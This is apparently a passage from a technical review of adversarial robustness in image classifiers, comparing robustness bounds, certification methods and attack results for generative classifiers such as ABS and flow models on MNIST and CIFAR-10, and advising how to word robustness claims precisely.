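For naive Bayes, the worst case is easy to find because the distributions for different features can change independently. Each feature's probability goes to its lowest allowed value under the predicted class and to its highest under the rival. Suppose there are two equally common classes and one yes-or-no feature, and that "yes" has a probability of 0.8 under class A and 0.2 under class B. An input with "yes" gets the label A. Under ε-contamination of the class probabilities and the feature probabilities, this label can first change at

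0.4(1 − δ)² = (0.2 + 0.8δ)(0.5 + 0.5δ)

which gives δ = 0.23. The model can therefore be substantially wrong without affecting the prediction. Yet changing the input's only feature flips the label at once, so the same prediction is as fragile as possible to changes in the input.

Detavernier and De Bock tested on 11 datasets whether robust predictions are more often correct. They rejected the least robust predictions first and measured accuracy on the rest. For naive Bayes with the chi-squared neighbourhood, accuracy was 82.2% after rejecting a tenth of the predictions and 93.1% after rejecting nine tenths. Accuracy averaged 88.4% over all rejection rates, compared with 88.2% for the best of six uncertainty measures. For generative forests, which combine many probabilistic decision trees, the best averages were 88.0% for robustness and 87.7% for uncertainty.

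The paper doesn't name a best measure, because the differences are small and depend on the rejection rate. Its method has the practical advantage of not requiring retraining, whereas three of the uncertainty measures need an ensemble of retrained classifiers.

For prototype classifiers, Saralajew and colleagues show that half the gap is exactly how far all the prototypes can move, each in its own direction, before the label of a fixed input can change. An attacker who moves the input has less freedom, because a single movement changes the distances to both classes' prototypes. Half the gap is therefore only a lower bound on how far the input must move to change its label.

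The ABS bound also applies to both errors in the decoders' images and changes to the input. If every decoder's image is off by up to r and an attacker moves the input by up to ε, the label stays the same as long as r + ε is below the bound.

### Agreement with people and natural changes

None of these distances indicates how closely a classifier's judgements match a person's. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) tested this in *Controversial Stimuli* by adjusting each image until two models assigned it to different classes, then asking people which digits or objects they saw. When models agree on nearly all ordinary images, the images they disagree on are the most useful for finding out which model is closer to human judgement.

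On the MNIST task, ABS predicted people's answers best. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a hybrid model that learns both to label images and to model their distribution. No model fully explained people's answers. The MNIST result supports the idea that ABS relies on the shape of the digit, but it is not evidence for any particular perturbation distance, because the test images were newly constructed rather than made by changing existing images as little as possible.

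Under natural distribution shift, the test images come from another source, such as a different hospital or part of the world, and nobody has chosen them to fool the classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports that generative classifiers achieve the best results to date on five standard benchmarks of this kind for images and text. Its explanation is that a discriminative classifier can rely on a shortcut, such as a background that usually accompanies the label, while a generative classifier has to model the other features too.

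The advantage is not universal. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues, which failed on every attacked image, was at most slightly more robust than discriminative networks to common corruptions such as blur and noise. A perturbation bound does little to predict either result, because a new camera or background changes an image by far more than any distance reported in this section.

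### Comparisons to avoid

Robustness results at the same perturbation size are not directly comparable if they use different norms. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) certifies about 95% of MNIST digits at a size of 0.3, taking into account how the computer rounds numbers, while CROWN-IBP certifies 93.0% at 0.3. The 0.3 in the 2026 paper is almost certainly an L2 distance, because Voráček and Hein list the training method for its networks among those for L2. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, an L2 distance of 0.3 is a change of about 0.011 per pixel, compared with 0.3 per pixel for CROWN-IBP.

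Datasets differ in how far apart their classes are. *Cascading Robustness Verification* puts the L-infinity distance between a training image and the nearest one from another class at about 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. Two images with different labels can't both be safe from perturbations larger than half the distance between them. A perturbation size of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable test on MNIST, but no classifier can pass it on CIFAR-10.

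Even in the same norm, distances are not directly comparable between images with different numbers of pixels. An L2 distance of 0.5, if spread evenly, changes each value by 0.018 on an MNIST image, 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0013 on a full-size ImageNet photograph.

Averages depend on which images and target classes they include. Schott and colleagues count misclassified images as zero in their attack results, while Weng and colleagues leave them out. For one MNIST network, the mean L2 CLEVER score was 0.72 for a change to any other class and 1.26 for a change to the least likely class. A mean from one paper is also not directly comparable with a median from another.

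The name of a training method is not enough to identify a result. The CROWN-IBP network in Voráček and Hein's comparison has a certified accuracy of 93.0% at a perturbation size of 0.3, while the one in the 2026 tests has only 88.3% at 0.2, even though smaller perturbations are easier to certify against.

| Measure | Quantity | Direction of error | Cost | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median attack distance | Size that flips half the images | Too high if attacks are weak | Many attacks per image | The rest of the curve |
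| Accuracy under attack | Share still correct at one size | Too high if attacks are weak | Many attacks per image | All other sizes |
| ABS lower bound | Estimated safe distance per image | Too low from the formula, too high from a missed rival | Latent searches for every class | Any proof that the search succeeded |
| Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee | Proved safe distance per image | Too low | A formula and a binary search | Networks with more than one hidden layer |
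| Exact prototype distance | Minimal perturbation per image | None, apart from rounding | About half a second per MNIST image | Classifiers that are not based on L2 prototypes |
| Certified accuracy from a verifier | Share proved safe at one size | Too low | From seconds to hours per image | Robustness that the proof method cannot show |
| Randomized smoothing | Safe distance for a vote over noisy copies | Usually too low, rarely too high by chance | Thousands of votes per image | The classifier without the vote |
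| CLEVER | Estimated safe distance per image | Either way, far too high with masked gradients | 512,000 gradients per rival class | Steep regions between samples |
| Model robustness | Change in probabilities that flips a label | None for the chosen neighbourhood, apart from rounding | Low, with no retraining | Changes to the input |
| Controversial images | Agreement with human judgements | Depends on the images and participants | An experiment with people | The smallest harmful change |
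| Accuracy under natural shift | Share correct on data from a new source | Depends on the benchmark | One run over the new test set | Deliberate attacks |

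## What a bound shows about robustness, and what it does not

A certificate of radius r for an image proves that no change smaller than r, in the stated norm, alters the label this classifier gives it. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every weight, has unlimited computing time and uses a method that nobody has invented yet. For this reason Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, see certification as a way out of the contest in which each new defence lasts only until the next attack. (ℓp is the family of norms that includes L2 and L-infinity.) With a smoothed classifier, however, the attacker must not know the noise that will be used in the votes, because the theorem covers the average over all noise and not one predictable sample of it.

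Mangal and colleagues call a certifier sound if it never declares an image safe when a permitted change could flip its label. If a sound certifier can't certify an image, the image may still be safe, because the proof may be too loose, as the half-gap bound was for prototype classifiers. The estimated bound for ABS isn't sound, because a missed rival reconstruction can make it too large.

### A fixed label can be a wrong label

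A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a useless classifier that ignores its input and votes for the same class with probability 0.75. At a noise level of 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a certified radius of 0.34.

Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the classifier labels correctly. This requires knowing the correct labels, which are available for a test set but not in use, where an image may also already be adversarial. Such an image can still have a positive bound, but it may be a bound on the distance back to the correct class.

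The bound does help if we know how far the attacker can move an image. Suppose it shows that no perturbation smaller than 0.7 changes the received image's label, and the attacker can have moved the image by at most 0.5. The original is then within 0.5 of the received image, so the classifier gives both the same label. That label may still be wrong, but only if the classifier also mislabels the original, in which case the attacker didn't cause the error.

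Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where no adversarial example exists. The attacker still can't find one within the radius of a valid certificate, but may find one beyond it faster. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

A large radius can itself be a fault. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter what people see, such as a change of 20 pixels that turned a 3 into a 5. They tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity size of 0.4. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images the researchers had altered automatically within that limit, and on 12% of the images they had altered by hand. It disagreed with people because its label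 stayed the same, as the certificates guaranteed, even after the digit had changed.

At a size of 0.3, the usual test for MNIST, the hand-made changes altered people's answers for 26% of images, compared with 88% at 0.4. The ABS figure of 0.690 is too small to change the digit people see, since an L2 change of that length can't turn even one pixel from black to white. Binary ABS's median L0 distance of 36 pixels is harder to interpret, because if 20 well-chosen pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, a classifier that gives the same label after 36 pixels change may sometimes be wrong about the new digit.

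### Nearly perfect models with mistakes close by

People often expect a better likelihood model to be a more robust classifier. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, constructed a counterexample. The inputs are points in a space of d dimensions, and two equally common classes occupy nested regions around the origin:

- Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell, at distances between 1 and 1 + Δ from the origin. A small share λ₁ lies in the ball inside that shell.
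- Class 1 lies almost entirely in a separate shell, at distances between 2 and 3. A much smaller share λ₂ lies in the inner ball.

The points are spread evenly within each region. Because λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, an input in the inner ball almost certainly belongs to class 0.

The model is exact for class 1. Its one simplification is to spread class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

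Take Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁶, with 784 dimensions as in an MNIST image. The volume of a ball grows with the 784th power of its radius, so the inner ball holds only one part in 1.1⁷⁸⁴, or 2.8 × 10³², of the larger ball's volume. The model therefore assigns almost no class 0 probability to the inner ball, although one in 10,000 class 0 inputs falls there. This error hardly affects the usual measure of fit, the KL divergence between the data and the model, which is about 0.003 in one direction and 0.00005 in the other.

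In the inner ball, however, the model's likelihood for class 1 is 10²⁶ times its likelihood for class 0. The model therefore labels inputs there class 1 with near certainty, although they belong to class 0 with 99% probability. Almost half of all inputs are class 0 points in the thin shell, and a perturbation of at most 0.1 can move any of them into the inner ball. Fetaya and colleagues say that about half of all inputs are vulnerable, and they prove that more than a third are.

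The move inwards also raises the model's overall likelihood, so a detector that rejects only unlikely inputs lets the altered ones through. "Undetectable" is still a little strong, because with these numbers a detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods would catch every such attack and wrongly reject only one genuine input in 20,000. But other values of λ₁ and λ₂ reduce the increase to a factor of about 100, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between real images.

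The construction depends on high dimension. In two dimensions, the inner ball would make up 83% of the larger one, so the model would assign most of class 0's probability to a place where almost none of the class lies, and the divergence would be large. In many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the region of confident mistakes can be so small that the data almost never fall in it, while half the data lie within 0.1 of it. That region barely affects the divergence, which is an average over the data, but an attacker can deliberately choose inputs there. For Δ = 0.1, divergences below 0.01 and 99% confidence, the proof's conditions hold in 175 or more dimensions.

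None of this shows that trained models contain such regions. It shows that a good fit to the data doesn't rule them out.

### What the class label is worth in training

Fetaya and colleagues also give a reason why likelihood training may produce weak classifiers. The log-likelihood of an image x together with its label y splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

A model that ignores the classes and assigns each of C labels the same probability loses log C on the second part. For ten classes that is 2.3 in natural logarithms, or 3.3 bits. The first part runs to thousands of bits. The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues needs 3.11 bits per pixel value, or about 9,550 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. A deeper version was no more accurate, although it needed only 3.08 bits per pixel value. That reduction comes to 92 bits per image, 28 times the loss from ignoring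 the classes.

PixelCNN++, a model that generates an image pixel by pixel, is a more extreme case. When Fetaya and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for likelihood alone, it needed 3.05 bits per pixel value and labelled 25% of images correctly. Adding a heavily weighted classification term to the training objective raised its accuracy to 86% but made it a worse model of the images, at 3.34 bits per pixel value.

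The same arithmetic applies to confidence. For ten classes, a probability of at least 99.999% for the right label requires a gap of no more than

log 10 + log(0.99999/0.00001) = 13.8

between the right class's log-likelihood and every other. (Fetaya and colleagues give about 6, which is the value in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods differ between ordinary images by far more than that, so an image paired with the wrong label doesn't look like an outlier to the model. For a robustness bound, this means that the gap between scores is a small difference between large numbers. A moderate slope in either score can use it up quickly unless the two scores move together and the proof takes account of that.

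Good likelihoods and good accuracy can coexist, as Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier shows, but PGD still fooled it on every image tested.

### Flow models on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues tested flow models, which turn an image into a latent vector of the same size through reversible steps. The likelihood is exact, so a loose ELBO can't explain any failure. They gave the label extra weight in training and reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 83% on CIFAR-10. They also added a detector that rejects images with a low likelihood.

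They ran two attacks, each in two versions, one aimed only at the classifier and one aimed at both the classifier and the detector. The first was the Boundary Attack, which was also used to test ABS. The second was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients and tries to keep the change small. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and got past the detector, followed by the share that fooled the classifier, whether or not they were detected.

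| Attack | MNIST, L2 size 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 size 0.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, classifier only | 0% / 100% | 0% / 97% |
| Boundary, classifier only | 43% / 82% | 67% / 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, detector too | 17% / 100% | 6% / 99% |
| Boundary, detector too | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Fetaya and colleagues conclude that their models are robust on MNIST but fail completely on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is clear, because the detector missed every attack of the last kind even though it was strict enough to reject 21% of genuine test images.

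The conclusion about MNIST is too generous. An attacker can use whichever attack works, and 43% of the Boundary attacks got past the detector although they did not take it into account. The zeros in the last row probably reflect a weakness of the attack, which starts from a real image of another class and has to reach the target without passing through any image that the detector rejects. Without the detector, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the classifier on every digit at an L2 size of 1.5, where ABS kept 80% accuracy under attack.

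To find out why the modified Boundary Attack performed so differently on the two datasets, the researchers blended pairs of images from different classes, using 100 proportions for each pair. On MNIST, the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than real photographs. An attacker could therefore gradually change a CIFAR-10 image from one class to another without producing an image with a low likelihood.

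They then put MNIST digits on backgrounds cut from CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still easy to classify, with 98% accuracy, but blends of these images again had high likelihoods. This suggests that the failure comes from the amount of detail unrelated to the class rather than from classes that are hard to tell apart.

### When the best possible classifier is fragile

A small distance to the boundary may be due to the data rather than a bad model. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested this with classifiers that use the true distribution of each class. No classifier can be more accurate than these Bayes-optimal ones, so if one of them is fragile, the data is the cause.

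For two well-separated Gaussian classes with the same spread, the optimal classifier withstands almost any change shorter than half the distance between the means. Richardson and Weiss extend this to classes made of many flat surfaces with a little noise around each. If the noise is equally small everywhere and the surfaces are equally spread out, nearly every input is safe up to half the smallest distance between surfaces of different classes. This distance is (d − a)/2 with a = 0, and the result holds in any number of dimensions.

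Unequal spreads change the result. Suppose two equally common classes are centred on the same point along some direction, with a spread of 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. Their densities are equal at a distance of

0.01 × √(2 ln 100) = 0.03

from the centre, so no correctly labelled input of the narrow class is more than 0.03 from the boundary. The classifier is right 98.7% of the time, and no other rule based on that direction does better. As the narrow spread shrinks towards zero, so does the distance. With images, this could happen if one class always had a perfectly black corner and the other didn't. A trace of grey in the corner would then be strong evidence for the second class.

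Richardson and Weiss checked the theory on realistic images. They fitted models of the surface type to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then drew new images from those models so that they knew the optimal classifier exactly. Fooling the optimal classifier for male and female faces required an average L2 change of 3.3 when the noise was equal. After they added one much noisier component to each class, the average change needed fell to 0.9, which is almost invisible in these images.

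Ordinary training can also make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. On the equal-noise data for smiling and unsmiling faces, the optimal classifier withstood an average change of 3.14, while a convolutional network withstood only 0.86. Training on up to a million images did not improve this significantly. A support vector machine, an older method that looks for a wide margin between classes, reached 2.23. These distances all come from attacks, so the large ones could be overestimates.

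Richardson and Weiss note, in discussing ABS, that a classifier built on the true model of each class can be arbitrarily fragile if the classes' spreads are unequal enough. ABS uses the same σ for every digit, which rules out one source of this inequality. Giving each digit its own σ might fit the data better but also bring the decision boundaries closer to the inputs.

Whether these small changes count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. Richardson and Weiss count any change of label. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead compares the prediction with the truth, and shows that under this definition a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the input space. If the data leave gaps, adversarial examples can exist. A perturbation bound uses only the classifier's label, so it doesn't show whether a change of label is a mistake or is correct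 because the true class also changed.

### From digits to photographs

The robustness of ABS on MNIST has not carried over to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues reached an accuracy of only 54%. The bound would therefore be zero for at least the 46% of test images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance is part of the explanation. The class scores of ABS and its bound both rely on it. MNIST images that are close in Euclidean distance usually show the same digit, but on photographs the distance matches human perception poorly. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. If the image has 224 by 224 pixels, random noise of the same L2 size changes each value by only about 0.05.

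Pixel distance also makes the bound hard to use on photographs. A VAE with a short latent vector can't reproduce fur or foliage in detail, so the distance a to the image's own reconstruction is large, and much of the same error appears in the distance d to the nearest rival. The bound depends on d − a, which may be tiny or negative. A better measure of distance is hard to find, because Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification problem itself.

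Zimmermann and colleagues also rule out the odd likelihoods of blended images as the explanation for their classifier's fragility. They repeated the blending test with 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier correctly gave the blends lower likelihoods than the real photographs, even though it had no robustness at all.

They mention one more possible explanation, the size of the latent space. ABS has eight latent dimensions, and Chen, Xie and Zhu had found it less robust with more, which led them to suggest limiting the power of the generative model. The score-based classifier has as many latent dimensions as the image has values. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the flow models on every MNIST digit, which fits either explanation, because they also have a full-size latent space and don't compare images with reconstructions. So an easy dataset is not enough to make a generative classifier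 robust. No published experiment separates the effect of Euclidean distance from that of a small latent space.

Results on other measures of robustness may also differ between kinds of generative classifier. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tested a classifier built from a visual autoregressive model, which generates images from coarse to fine. The classifier did not show the robustness to distribution shift that earlier work had reported for diffusion classifiers.

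### What the objections leave standing

Defenders of likelihood bounds can accept the counterexample with the nested shells. It shows that a well-fitted model isn't always robust, but a bound for a single input doesn't assume that it is. The model's decision boundary lies at distance 1 from the origin, and a typical class 0 input lies at almost 1.1. A sound bound for that input would be at most 0.1, correctly indicating that the input is fragile. Fetaya and colleagues themselves treat ABS as proof that a generative classifier can be very robust in practice.

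ABS's defenders can also point to its adversarial images, many of which look ambiguous, though Latent Descent produces blends of two digits by design. Schott and colleagues would count MNIST as solved only when a model reaches 99% accuracy and its adversarial images look to people as if they could belong to either class. This is a better goal than making the distance as large as possible, because people's own answers change easily at an L-infinity size of 0.4.

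Averaging over noise gives diffusion classifiers certificates for photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These require only that changes within the certified radius don't alter what people see, not that Euclidean distance matches perception. A radius of 0.5 is far below the distance of 19 needed to replace the goldfinch. Mangal and colleagues similarly defend such norms as a minimum requirement. A classifier that fails under tiny changes isn't fit for safety-critical use, but one that passes may still fail when someone rotates the image or changes the lighting.

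### How to word a claim

Here is a claim about ABS that goes too far:

> ABS is provably robust to all perturbations of up to 0.69 on MNIST.

"Provably" is wrong because the calculation assumes that a numerical search found the nearest rival reconstruction, and that ABS itself always finds the best latent vector. "All perturbations" leaves out the norm: a change of 0.69 to every pixel would be an L2 change of 19. "Up to 0.69" treats an average as if it applied to each image, when some images may have a bound of zero. A correct version is longer:

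Schott and colleagues estimate that flipping ABS's label for an MNIST test image takes an L2 change of at least 0.690 on average, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The bound for each image holds only if the search found the nearest reconstruction from another class and ABS finds the best latent vector for the image's original class on the altered image.
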